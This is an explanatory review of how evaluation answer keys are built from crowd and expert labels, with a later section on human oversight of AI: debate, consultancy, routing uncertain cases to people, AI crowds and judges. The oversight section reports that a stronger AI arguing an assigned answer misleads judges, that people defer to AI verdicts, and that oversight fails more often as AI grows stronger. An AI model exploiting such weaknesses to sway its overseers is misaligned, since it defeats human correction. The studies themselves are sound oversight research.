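| The item shows enough to settle the answer | People agree on a guess |
| Some voters can recognise the answer | Everyone chooses the familiar name |
| Voters judge separately | Ten votes may be worth only two or three |
| Someone can check the answer later, preferably by another method | Errors stay in the key and nobody can count them |

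Species identification also often fails to meet these conditions. A photo of a slug may not show the organs that distinguish its species, and there may be no voters skilled enough to identify an obscure weevil. A tester in another field has to check the conditions for each kind of item, since they can hold for some kinds and not others within a single profession.

### Crowds and medical images

Spotting malaria parasites in a blood cell comes close to the ideal, because the cell is either infected or not, and a microscope image usually shows which. *Applications of crowdsourcing in health* describes a game in which untrained players sorted infected cells from healthy ones. They classified 99% of the cells correctly, identifying 95.1% of the infected cells and 99.4% of the healthy ones.

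Even that accuracy can leave many wrong labels in a rare category. If one cell in 100 is infected, then out of 10,000 cells the players would catch about 95 of the 100 infected ones and wrongly flag about 59 healthy ones. As a result, 38% of the cells labelled "infected" would be healthy.

Non-experts found photographs of the retina harder to classify. In *The Accuracy and Reliability of Crowdsource Annotations of Digital Retinal Images*, online workers classified 84 photos after a short training exercise. Compared with expert grading, their answers had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 71%. A key built from single answers like these would mark nearly three in ten healthy eyes as diseased.

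*Gamified Crowdsourcing as a Novel Approach to Lung Ultrasound Data Set Labeling* (Duggan, Jin and colleagues, 2024) compared a crowd with individual specialists. Ultrasound clips of the lungs can show bright streaks called B-lines, a sign of congestion. Viewers classified each clip as showing no B-lines, separate B-lines or merged B-lines. Six specialists labelled 393 clips; 195 were used to train the users of a phone app and 198 to test them. Anyone could compete for small cash prizes, but an opinion counted only if the user had matched the existing label on at least 80% of recent practice clips.

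| What the clip showed, according to most of the specialists | Clips | Average specialist's match | Crowd's match |
|---|---|---|---|
| No B-lines | 138 | 91.5% | 99.3% |
| Separate B-lines | 36 | 63.9% | 50.0% |
| Merged B-lines | 24 | 79.2% | 79.2% |
| All clips | 198 | 85.0% | 87.9% |

The crowd did slightly better than the average specialist overall, though the difference could be due to chance. Its lead came from the 70% of clips with no B-lines. With all three classes weighted equally, the crowd scored 76.1% and the specialists 78.2%. About 88% of the labels in an evaluation set built from this crowd would be correct, but half of those for clips with separate B-lines would be wrong, so the set would be unfit for testing whether an AI system can recognise separate B-lines.

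The specialists' 85.0% is also slightly inflated, because each specialist's own vote helped decide the correct answer, as the botanists' votes apparently did in Pl@ntNet's test. Duggan and colleagues therefore also scored each specialist against the other five. The specialists' average fell to 80.8%, while the crowd's agreement with these five-person panels was 87.4%.

About 45% of the users reported medical experience, and they supplied nearly two thirds of the opinions that counted, so the crowd was less amateur than the word suggests. A more serious limit is the lack of a better standard than the specialists, who were unanimous on only about half of the test clips. Duggan and colleagues note that medicine has no established way to define the right answer for B-lines other than expert opinion. The fifth condition was therefore only partly met.

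Experts can also disagree because the labels are too fine. In *Agreement Between Experts and an Untrained Crowd for Identifying Dermoscopic Features*, Kentley, Weber and colleagues (2023) started with 31 features that dermatologists look for in magnified pictures of skin lesions. Twenty specialists agreed so poorly on most of them that the researchers merged the 31 into nine broader features and then dropped three of those. Even for "dots", one of the six remaining features, the typical pair of specialists had an agreement score of only 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

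The crowd and a second group of dermatologists then labelled the six broad features. Within each group, members agreed most on blood vessels and much less on dots and globules. In the lung study, the clips that divided the crowd also tended to divide the specialists. Disagreement in the crowd is therefore a useful sign that an item needs an expert, though the expert may not be able to settle it either.

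### Doctors judging an AI's advice

HealthBench, a large test of medical AI, relies on physicians to judge whether an AI system's response in a conversation meets a given criterion. These judgements can't be checked with a microscope or scan. HealthBench reports agreement of 55% to 75% between physicians, and about the same between physicians and the AI model that grades responses.

Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 29,511 of these cases and found that physicians disagreed on 22.5% of them. Much of the agreement on the other 77.5% could be due to chance. The physicians answered "met" 77% of the time, and two people who answered "met" at random that often would agree on about 65% of cases.

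Some physicians were stricter than others, but that explained little of their disagreement. They disagreed much more often when the conversation left out information or was ambiguously worded.

| Kind of conversation | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Medicine itself has no clear answer | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing information or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

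Medical uncertainty made no difference, possibly because physicians can agree that the evidence is unclear and therefore that a good response should admit it. They have a harder time agreeing when one assumes the patient is a healthy adult and another doesn't.

If missing information caused all of the difference, supplying it would cut disagreement in these cases from about 19% to 13%. That would be worth doing, and it takes no extra expert time per item. But most of the variation would remain, since this distinction explains only about 3% of it.

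HealthBench also shows why two experts per item may not be enough. In 94.1% of cases only two physicians voted, so most disagreements were ties. A third physician would break a tie, but a two-to-one vote on a borderline response is weak evidence that the majority is right.

A later test can sometimes settle a medical question, but the test may itself need interpretation. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists reading breast biopsies agreed with the reference diagnosis in 75.3% of all cases but only 48% of borderline ones. In another study, pathologists who saw the same borderline biopsy twice gave the same reading 53% of the time. An evaluation team can measure this consistency with little extra work by repeating a few items, unannounced, in the set an expert labels. If experts often contradict themselves, the answer key can't be much more reliable than they are.

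### When disagreement isn't a mistake

Some questions, such as whether a comment is abusive or a joke, may have no single answer for experts to find. Munir and colleagues argue that a majority vote on such a comment erases the minority's reaction. They cite work in which changing the members of a "jury" of labellers changed 14% of decisions about whether comments were toxic.

Professionals may not be the right people to settle these questions, either. In studies of simplified text, academic and clinical experts often overestimated what people with intellectual disabilities could understand. Evaluators who want to know whether those readers understand a text should ask them.

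Some disagreement about contested material is error. Munir and colleagues report that labellers disagreed on as much as 71% of possible hate speech from conflict zones, and that discussion among local experts could resolve disputes by bringing out the context. Where discussion resolves a dispute, some of the original labellers had presumably misunderstood a phrase. Others may have understood it and still disagreed about whether it was hateful. Asking labellers for a short reason helps to distinguish misunderstanding from disagreement about what counts as hateful.

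Where disagreements remain, the answer key should record how many people gave each answer and who they were. If 60% of the intended readers find a comment abusive, a tester can measure how close an AI system's prediction comes to 60%, instead of marking the system wrong for siding with the other 40%.

### Before anyone votes

Where a right answer exists, the tester has to decide in advance which answers are possible and what evidence each one needs. For *Explainability of a Deep Learning Model for Mediastinal Lymph Node Station Classification*, three specialists identified which structures an AI system was attending to in ultrasound images of the chest. They wrote the guidelines together and practised on 391 examples before working alone. All the examples came from one patient, so the guidelines may not cover problems that arise with other patients.

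The tester should then divide the items by difficulty and rarity. In a set of 10,000 insect photos, a ladybird with no local lookalikes belongs in a different group from a weevil that differs visibly from its relatives only in the shape of its snout. With these groups, the tester can give the hard items more votes and more expert attention, and report label accuracy separately for each group.

Sorting records by the volunteers' labels can hide the errors the experts are looking for. If volunteers give the rare white mushroom *Amanita suballiacea* the name of its better-known lookalike, checking all the records labelled *suballiacea* won't find the misnamed ones. Lookalikes should therefore go into the same group, whatever names the volunteers gave them.

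### Collecting the votes

Volunteers should vote without seeing one another's answers or an AI system's suggestion. Munir and colleagues found repeated evidence that people tend to confirm a plausible machine suggestion, since disagreeing takes more work. Hiding the suggestion matters more in an evaluation set than on a platform, because the suggestion may have come from the system being tested or one much like it.

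Feedback needs similar care because it can teach users the crowd's mistakes. In the lung study, users saw the right answer after each practice clip, which is a sensible way to train them. But once the best users had agreed on an unlabelled clip, their answer also became a practice answer for everyone else. New users could therefore earn a good score partly by learning to repeat the crowd's errors. Practising only on expert-labelled items would avoid this.

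The number of votes each item needs depends on the task. In the lung study, seven opinions per item from qualified users did nearly as well as the full set, which averaged 41 per item. Seven opinions from unqualified users might have done much worse.

Voters also need a way to avoid guessing. It helps to offer "I can't tell" and "nobody could tell from this picture" as separate answers. The first is a reason to ask someone else. If experts agree with the second, "cannot be determined" becomes the right answer for that item. The chest specialists had a "not interpretable" option for this purpose.

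When labellers can give coarser answers, such as a genus, counting only exact answers can hide their agreement. *Fully automatic HER2 tissue segmentation for interpretable HER2 scoring* describes this problem for breast-cancer tissue. If three of five labellers see invasive tumour but each gives it a different grade, and the other two see no invasive tumour, then "no invasive tumour" wins with two votes against one for each grade, although most of the labellers saw a tumour. The researchers therefore counted votes on the broad category first and, if invasive tumour won, took the middle grade.

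Species identifications can't be averaged, so if the voters can't agree on a species, the genus becomes the answer, as on iNaturalist. The tester also has to decide how to score an AI system that names a species when the answer key gives only the genus; marking it correct would reward guessing.

### Where the experts' time should go

In the lung study, when at least 80% of the crowd's opinions agreed, 96% of the labels matched the specialists' majority. Duggan and colleagues suggest accepting such labels and sending only the others to experts. This resolves disputes efficiently but leaves errors in the agreed labels uncorrected, and those errors may be concentrated in one class. Experts should therefore also review a random sample of the agreed items, mixed in with the disputed ones so that they can't tell which is which.

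Suppose volunteers agree on 8,000 of 10,000 photos and dispute 2,000. If the experts take all the disputed photos and 200 of the others, they have 2,200 to label. At the lung specialists' rate of about four clips a minute, this would take one person about nine and a half hours. Insects that are hard to identify would take far longer. If the experts don't have time for every disputed item, they should label a random sample of them. Dropping the other disputed items without saying so would make the test easier than the work it is supposed to represent.

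Experts should also label items separately before discussing them. The chest specialists accepted a label when two of the three had chosen it independently, and met only to discuss images on which all three differed. They calculated their agreement from the answers they gave before the meeting, so discussion did not inflate it.

It can still help for experts to meet and agree on their criteria. In *Clinically aligned artificial intelligence for glaucoma diagnosis*, disagreement about whether a photo showed glaucoma damage to the optic nerve fell from 39% to 23% after specialists had done this. They settled the images that stayed ambiguous by majority vote, though "cannot be determined" might have been a better label for some of them.

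The same kind of check works on an existing dataset. For *A multi-task and explainable swin transformer framework for cross-scale computational pathology*, two pathologists independently reviewed 1,555 randomly chosen images of cancer tissue. They mostly agreed with the existing labels, but both rejected some, including an image labelled connective tissue that both identified as mucus. Errors were more common in three of the eight tissue types, which a single average for the dataset would have hidden.

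The tester should keep every vote, along with its date, the guidelines in force and any AI suggestion the voter had seen. Correct answers can also change after voting ends. A Colombian porcupine was recognized as a separate species, *Coendou vossi*, only in 2025, so an older answer key may use an outdated name for it. The tester should correct the key in a new numbered version and keep the old one, so that a change in the answers isn't mistaken for a change in the model's performance.

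### What 200 checked items can show

Suppose the experts check 200 of the 8,000 agreed photos and find six wrong labels. The estimated error rate is 3%, but another random 200 might have contained three wrong labels, or ten. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 1% to 6%, so the 8,000 photos could include about 90 to 500 wrong labels.

Even if the experts settled every disputed photo correctly, up to about 5% of the whole answer key could still be wrong, which is enough to reverse the ranking of two models with similar scores. Checking four times as many photos (800) and finding 24 errors would give the same 3% estimate but only halve the uncertainty, to an interval of about 2% to 4%.

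A set of labels can contain errors even if a random sample has none. If 1% of the labels were wrong, the chance of finding no errors in a random sample of 300 would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. Finding none in 300 therefore makes an error rate above 1% unlikely. When a sample has no errors, dividing 3 by the number of labels checked gives an approximate upper limit on the error rate, which is 3% for 100 labels and 10% for 30.

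Correcting the six errors barely changes the key, but they may help the experts find others. If five of the six involve the same two species, the experts can check every photo labeled as either one. The tester then needs a new random sample to measure the improved key's accuracy, because the first sample was used to decide which labels to check.

### Combining the crowd's labels with the experts'

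The experts' random sample can also be used as a test set by itself. If experts label 500 photos drawn at random from the whole set of 10,000, including disputed ones, and a model gets 88% of them right, its accuracy on the whole set is 88%, give or take 2.8 points. That is precise enough for many purposes, and in those cases using the volunteers' labels as well would only add a risk of error.

When the tester needs a more precise figure, *prediction-powered inference* can combine the two. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for scientists who have a few careful measurements and a great many predictions from an AI model. Here the volunteers' labels take the place of the predictions:

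estimated accuracy = match with crowd on all items + (match with experts on sample − match with crowd on sample)

Suppose the model matches the crowd on 90% of all photos. On the 500 that experts also labelled, it matches the crowd on 91% and the experts on 88%. The crowd's labels overstated the model's accuracy by three points on this sample, so the method subtracts three points from its score on the full set, giving an estimate of 90 + (88 − 91) = 87%.

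The result is one point lower than the estimate from the experts' sample alone. The model scored slightly higher against the crowd's labels on the sample than on the full set, which suggests that the sample happened to be a little easy for it.

The precision of the estimate depends on how often the two kinds of label give the model a different mark. For a 95% interval, the margin is

1.96 × √(v/n + w/N)

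where n is the number of photos in the expert sample and N the number with crowd labels. The variance of the difference between a photo's two marks is v, and w is the variance of the crowd's marks. Say that 20 of the 500 photos count as right only by the crowd's label and 5 only by the experts'. Then v is about 0.049 and w is 0.09, which gives a margin of 2.0 points. The experts would have had to label nearly 1,000 photos to get that margin by themselves.

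If the crowd's labels are poor, the method can give a wider margin of error than the experts' labels alone. If the AI's answers matched only the crowd's label on 45 photos and only the experts' label on 30, the estimate would still be 87%, but the margin would grow to 3.4 points. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version that multiplies both crowd figures by an adjustable weight. The estimate is 87% at a weight of 1, 87.5% at one half, and 88% at 0, where only the experts' labels count. With the right weight, the margin should be no wider than with the experts' labels alone.

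### What could make the estimate wrong

The method can correct for biased volunteers, but only if experts check a random sample of the photos. Suppose experts choose the photos themselves and prefer clear ones, on which the model agrees with the crowd 97% of the time and with the experts just as often. The correction is then zero, so the estimate stays at 90%. In *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) show that every method they tried, including one that uses only the checked items, gives a biased result when the reason an item went unchecked is related to its answer.

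The crowd's labels must also be independent of the experts' answers. If volunteers see those answers and change their votes, the model will match both kinds of label equally often on the sample, so the correction again falls to zero even though the labels on the other 9,500 photos are no better. The tester should save the crowd's labels before the experts start, as iNaturalist did in 2017. Using the 500 expert answers to tune the weights of the volunteers' votes causes a similar problem, which Song and colleagues call "double-dipping". It makes the labels look more accurate than they are and the margin too narrow.

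Every photo needs a crowd label and an answer from the model, so the tester needs a rule for photos on which the crowd did not agree. The method can only correct the score towards the experts' answers, so any mistake the experts share with the volunteers will remain in the estimate.

### Rare groups cost the most

A random sample of 500 photos contains about five from a group that makes up 1% of the set. We can learn almost nothing about that group from five photos, and the overall correction of three points may not apply to it, since volunteers make more mistakes on unfamiliar species. Checking 300 photos separately for each of 20 rare groups would take 6,000 expert judgements, nearly three times the 2,200 in the earlier plan. Some groups don't have 300 photos, and the only person who can identify them may not have time.

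The tester can instead include more photos from the rare groups. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) recommends a similar approach for reviewing AI system logs. In its example, mental-health crises make up only 5% of conversations but are critical to the assessment, so reviewers should sample them at a higher rate.

The overall error rate has to weight each group by its share of the full photo set. Suppose a rare group makes up 5% of the photos but half of the expert sample. If 20% of its labels are wrong, compared with 2% of the others, a plain average of the sample gives an error rate of 11%. The rate for the full set is 0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 2%, or 2.9%. The published results should include both the 2.9% and the 20%, because someone who wants to use the AI on rare species needs the error rate for that group.

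If a group has only 30 photos, the experts can check every one. The labels are then as accurate as the experts, but 30 photos are too few to distinguish a model that is right 80% of the time from one that is right 90% of the time. More crowd votes won't help, because they don't add photos. The tester can report how many of the 30 the model got right or combine the group with similar ones.

### Three animals and 10,000 photos from Colombia

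*Is conservation AI ready?* (Paez Salamanca, 2026), published in the *Biodiversity Data Journal* in November, shows how much depends on who supplied the answers. It begins with three animals from a conservation project in northern Colombia. The first was a small marsupial in a camera-trap picture. ChatGPT identified it as a relative of the raccoon that doesn't live in Colombia, although the prompt had named the country, and a specialist corrected the error. The second was the porcupine *Coendou vossi*, for which ChatGPT gave an outdated name, and the third was an armadillo with few verified records.

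These three field records are the closest the study comes to an expert-checked test, and only the marsupial record is backed by a named specialist. That record proves that this kind of mistake happens. The three records don't show how often it happens, because the author chose them to illustrate problems. Even if they had been a random sample and the AI had failed on all three, the true error rate could have been anywhere from about 29% to 100%.

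The main test used 10,000 photos of amphibians, birds, fishes, mammals and reptiles, with iNaturalist's Research Grade labels as the correct answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, already an older model when the study appeared, named the same species as the label for 9.5% of the photos. The publisher's summary, *New study maps where AI species identification fails* (Kyoseva, 2026), says the model "correctly identified" that share, although the test measured only agreement with volunteers' labels.

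In this case the difference can't change the overall conclusion. If 5% of the labels were wrong, the model's true accuracy on these photos could be at most 14.5%. iNaturalist found that 24% of names for rare North American insects were unconfirmed. Even if that share of the labels were wrong, the model's true accuracy could be at most 33.5%.

The comparison between common and rare species is less reliable. The model did better on species with more photos, but volunteers probably label those species more accurately too, so labeling errors may explain part of the difference. The study also required the model to name a species every time, so it doesn't show how the model would have done if it could stop at a genus, which Paez Salamanca recommends allowing in practice.

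In the typical fish family, the model's answer wasn't a fish in 18.8% of the photos where it got the species wrong. Volunteers seldom make that mistake, so errors in their labels probably don't explain it. Either the model failed in a very strange way or some photos and labels got mixed up during the test. A fish specialist could find out which by checking 100 randomly chosen mismatches.

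## How should people oversee AI work that few of them can judge?

People who can't judge an AI's answer tend to follow it, even when they have time to look for mistakes. In experiments, they did better when two AI models argued opposite sides, or when they saw the evidence without the AI's verdict. Experts still have to settle the hard cases and check a sample of the answers everyone accepted.

### How oversight differs from a test

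People who oversee an AI's work don't have the answer key that a tester has. Suppose an AI names insects found in imported flowers, and a port inspector has to decide whether to release each shipment. The inspector can accept the AI's name, correct it, or hold it until someone else has checked. The inspector has only a few minutes and sees the AI's answer first, whereas experts labelling an evaluation set have more time and can work without seeing the AI's answers. The inspector's mistakes are also harder to undo than errors in an answer key, because a beetle can't be recalled once it has left the port.

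*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes three roles. A person in the loop approves each decision, a person on the loop steps in on exceptions, and a person over the loop sets the goals and reviews overall results. eBird's reviewers are mostly on the loop, since filters send them the unusual records. When experts are scarce, they can't approve every decision, so less knowledgeable people or other AI systems have to make most of them.

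*Scalable oversight* means supervising an AI that may be better at the task than its supervisor. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight methods in production, so the evidence on them comes from experiments.

### Questioning the AI about its answer

In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people who could question a chatbot did better on exam questions and reading comprehension than the people or the chatbot alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed those data in *Confirmation bias* (2025) and found that, on the exam questions, people who went beyond one exchange with the chatbot were less likely to be right, though they may have talked longer about harder questions. Much of the gain may have come from people answering the questions they knew and copying the chatbot on the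 rest, which works only while people know things the AI doesn't.

Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people four questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. Each question had two possible answers, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 originally got three of the four right. People were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after questioning the model. They would have scored 75% by copying its original answers.

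Each of the 192 people had one question on which that original answer was wrong, and 72 still answered it correctly. In 20 of those cases, the model happened to support the right answer this time. In 40, people noticed contradictions in its answers, worked out the right answer from several questions, or both. Looking for contradictions won't work on a model whose mistakes are consistent.

In a second study, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions of this kind, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. They first saw GPT-4's answer and knew that it was usually right. After their research they were more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. Half of them also received an AI-written list of things to look up, but they were right no more often than the others (73% of the time, compared with 74%).

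Ten more people did the research without any AI answer and also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw the AI's answer. Ten people are too few to prove much, but the result suggests that showing everyone the same answer moves the scores of both good and poor researchers towards the AI's accuracy of 75%.

### Letting two AI models argue

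*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that researchers use the term consultancy for a situation where a person has to accept or reject one model's answer. In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge decides, in the hope that each model will expose weaknesses in the other's case that the judge would have missed.

Studies of AI debate from 2024 gave mixed results. Khan and colleagues let the debaters read a text that the judges couldn't see, and debate made both human and AI judges more accurate. But when a single AI argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time, a stronger AI persuaded judges more often and so made them less accurate. Kenton and colleagues used weaker AI models as judges and found that debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had no hidden text.

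In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on scientific and technological topics outside their expertise. In the debate condition, each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half the people to start with a false belief about the general topic.

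| Method | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| One AI argues for an answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Two AIs debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a majority vote in small groups | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The last two rows come from combining people's separate answers afterwards. Discussing the debate with each other did not improve people's accuracy, which was 63.0% before they talked and 62.2% after.

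Even with the best method, a third of the answers were wrong, compared with the half expected from random guessing. Answers given with a confidence of 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but they made up only 28% of all answers. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves and didn't have specialists check them, so the answer key may contain mistakes.

Oversight may become less reliable as AI improves. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites experiments with four oversight games in which debate worked best for a given gap in ability between overseer and AI, but every method failed more often as the AI grew stronger.

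### Sending people the uncertain cases

An AI can also answer most cases itself and leave the ones it is unsure about to people. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tried this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences written by Gemini. Online workers and an AI checked the sentences for factual errors. The AI was right on 87.7% of them, and the workers' majority vote was right on 80.6%.

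The researchers ran the AI 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by the share of runs that gave the same answer. On the 280 sentences where that share was 62% or less, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the workers 71.3%, so sending those sentences to the workers raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

Accuracy rose further, to 91.3%, when workers could also see the AI's search results and the quotations it had selected. Also showing them the AI's reasoning and verdict did not help overall, as they did better when the AI was right but worse when it was wrong. Jain and colleagues also cite research in which people relied less blindly on an AI if they had to decide before seeing its advice. The port inspector could also decide first.

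The researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so the reported gain may be slightly too high. Their labels also came from human raters, whose mistakes would limit any measured score. In a later round, practised workers were more accurate, but the quotations no longer helped them, and seeing the AI's verdict with its reasoning and confidence lowered their accuracy.

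The 1,638 sentences that no one checked are a larger problem. The published percentages imply that the AI got about 125 of them wrong, while the assisted workers got about 43 of their 280 wrong. About three quarters of the remaining errors were therefore in sentences on which the AI had seemed confident.

### Can AI models be the crowd?

If people are scarce, several AI models could vote instead. de-Marcos, Goyanes and Domínguez-Díaz (2026), in *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation*, propose this for sorting large collections of text. In their protocol, 10 to 15 models label each item separately and the most common answer becomes the label. They tested it with 11 models and 1,000 items from each of four datasets that already had human labels.

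| Task | Agreement among models (1 = perfect, 0 = chance) | Majority vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic of a news story | 0.90 | 87.4 | 91.3 |
| Positive or negative film review | 0.91 | 95.2 | 96.1 |
| What a Wikipedia entry describes | 0.93 | 98.5 | 98.7 |
| Why a paper cites another | 0.68 | 79.1 | 81.9 |
| The same, without definitions of the labels | 0.57 | 75.7 | 76.7 |

The last two columns give F1 scores out of 100, which are close to plain accuracy here. The vote scored lower than the best single model every time, though usually only slightly. Someone without human labels wouldn't know which model was best. de-Marcos and colleagues present the result as an approximation and treat disagreement as a warning that an item needs more attention.

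Agreement among the models was a poor guide to accuracy on the news stories. The models agreed almost as closely there as on the Wikipedia entries, yet their vote differed from the human label on one story in eight. Some of those labels may be wrong, but the models probably also made some of the same mistakes. The protocol estimates each model's skill by how often it matches the vote. By that measure, Grok 4.1 Fast came first on the news stories, although it matched the human labels only 86% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the human labels most often but came tenth of 11, because the vote counted against it, as it did against the specialist whom four beginners outvoted.

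Models from different companies make the same mistakes more often than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. Goel and colleagues (2025) separately found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

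An AI judge gives credit for any mistake it would have made itself. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, particularly ones from the same company. The judges underrated more accurate models, because a judge that has the wrong answer to a question will mark the right answer as wrong.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but a vote doesn't identify which one. When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

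*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. By the formula for effective votes, three voters with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent voters, and adding more could never raise that above 1.3. Three people with a correlation of 0.2 would be equivalent to about 2.1. Labeling errors may be more or less correlated than forecasting errors, but adding more models of this kind is clearly a weak substitute for adding people.

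Mixing models on a panel of AI judges helps a little. Carro and colleagues gave AI judges true or false beliefs and had them discuss debates. Discussion raised the accuracy of panels of seven that mixed several models from 58.3% to 64.3%. It lowered the accuracy of three copies of the same model that had to reach a consensus from 49.0% to 44.0%. Going from three judges to seven made no reliable difference to final accuracy.

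### Asking one model five times

The cheapest way to make a crowd from AI is to ask one model the same question several times. Weisz, Madhavapeddy and colleagues (2026) tested models on the official exam for people who assess extinction risk for the Red List of Threatened Species, which has too few assessors. The pass mark is 75%. On 101 questions, Claude Opus 5 averaged 96%, and taking the majority vote of five attempts raised its score to 99%. The same method raised the score of Qwen3.8 Flash, which runs on a desktop computer, from 81% to 87%.

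Taking the majority answer from repeated attempts removes slips, such as a misread number that the model gets right on most attempts, but not mistakes that the model usually makes. If Qwen's errors had been random, with a 19% chance on every attempt at every question, the majority of five would have been right about 95% of the time. It was right 87% of the time, which implies that most of Qwen's errors were ones it tended to repeat.

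An overseer needs the answer key to tell the two kinds apart. Without it, they see only five matching answers, which may all come from the same misunderstanding. Answers that differ are more informative, and Jain and colleagues' measure of confidence relied on this.

### Teaching an AI judge what experts look for

An AI judge could be more useful if experts first taught it their standards. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how Forum AI, a company that builds such judges, does this. In interviews, senior experts review actual AI responses and explain what they notice. A small team turns the interviews into written standards, which other experts use to label examples. Engineers adjust the AI judge until its labels match the experts' labels, then compare it with experts on examples not used in the adjustment.

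The first application was AI writing about the news. The judge's F1 scores were 0.81 for sorting cited sources into six types, 0.97 for flagging state-controlled outlets, and 0.86 for deciding whether a response was neutral. The experts' own agreement scores on these tasks were 0.83, 0.69 and 0.72.

Goldfarb and colleagues also asked two AI coding agents to build judges without the experts' help. On spotting poor sources, the expert-guided judge's agreement score with the experts was 0.79, while the agents' judges scored 0.30 and 0.03. The comparison probably exaggerates how much the experts' reasoning helped. The experts had decided what counted as a poor source, including commercial content and outlets writing outside their field. The agents had neither that definition nor any labelled examples, and they got only one chance to revise. Giving them a written definition might have closed much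 of the gap.

On which whole responses had good sources overall, even the expert-guided judge matched the experts only loosely, with a correlation of 0.37.

With this method, the experts do their work at the beginning. The company spent several hundred hours on interviews across different fields, and every new field needs its own experts and standards. That effort can be worthwhile for a million news answers, but a group of weevils with three specialists in the world may never have enough records to justify it. The judge will also repeat any mistake the experts share, and Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that an equally qualified panel might have set different targets.

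### Identification tips written by AI

iNaturalist has tried using AI to pass specialists' knowledge on to people instead. In December 2025 it released a demo, separate from the main site, with identification tips for about 150 species. iNaturalist (2025) explains in *Exploring New Ways to Learn from iNaturalist's Community Expertise* that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the tips from comments by 28 prolific identifiers and four staff members.

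Those 32 people had written about 1.27 million remarks and comments. iNaturalist removed short ones and those on observations without a species name, then kept only species with at least 50 remarks from at least three people. Users can open the comments behind each tip and vote on both the tip and the comments. iNaturalist collects the votes for the next round of updates, so they don't change a tip immediately.

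Supporters of the summaries liked having scattered advice in one place. *Exploring New Ways to Learn from iNaturalist's Community Expertise* reports that the top identifier of *Lucilia* blowflies in the Americas found the summaries clearer than the comments they summarized. Another user had tried to collect such comments by hand for southern Africa but found the collection impossible to maintain.

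Critics replied that some summaries were misleading in ways that only someone who already knew the species would notice. If an expert has to check every tip, they argued, iNaturalist might as well quote the expert. Others wanted a wiki that people could correct themselves. Some users threatened to delete their accounts, and good tips could not make up for the harm of losing specialists. Scientific American reports that iNaturalist apologised for poor communication about the project and assured users that it would not replace people's identifications.

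One user in the same thread described an experience that shows how a tip can mislead even when its sources are right. The user learned to recognise the convergent lady beetle by two converging lines behind its head and began confirming other people's records, then found out from a discussion on one record that two related species can have the same lines. The comments the user had learned from compared the beetle with a different genus, and the lines work well for that comparison. The user thought mistakes were unlikely because the lookalikes have less than a hundredth as many observations, but records of the rarer species end up under the common name when people rely on that assumption.

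Voting hadn't solved this problem because, as one user remarked, few people were voting. Beginners' votes wouldn't have caught it either, because beginners had no way of knowing about the missing lookalikes. Another user had begun repeating the same comment on many records so that the AI would settle on it. If a system counts each comment as separate evidence, one person's opinion can look like several people's.

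### Who can block an answer, and who can replace it?

A sensible starting rule, taken from the platforms, is that one qualified person can block an answer but needs further support to replace it. At the port, a specialist's doubt would hold the shipment, and changing the identification would require a second specialist's agreement or a DNA test.

The rule is harder to defend when the AI is better than the specialist. Suppose that in 1,000 cases the AI is right 98% of the time, the specialist is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. The specialist will block 18 of the AI's 20 wrong names, but also 98 of its 980 right ones. That may be worthwhile if a wrong name lets in a pest and a block delays some flowers by a day. In an emergency ward, 98 needless delays might do more harm than the 18 errors would have. The choice depends on whether there is something safe to do while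 people check. iNaturalist, for example, falls back to a genus.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that oversight methods rely on one person being able to judge each part of a task correctly, but experts may disagree about some parts. A block may then reflect one expert's view of an open question. Requiring experts to give a reason for every block would help, since a second expert could see whether the first had found a mistake or only wanted more certainty.

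Requiring more people to agree before an answer is replaced can also leave known errors in place, as happens on iNaturalist when the original voters have left the site. An overseer can avoid this by counting only people who have looked at the evidence and will respond to questions. Two specialists who judge separately would then be enough, and the answer can stay "undetermined" if there is no second specialist.

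### How much should the AI's vote count?

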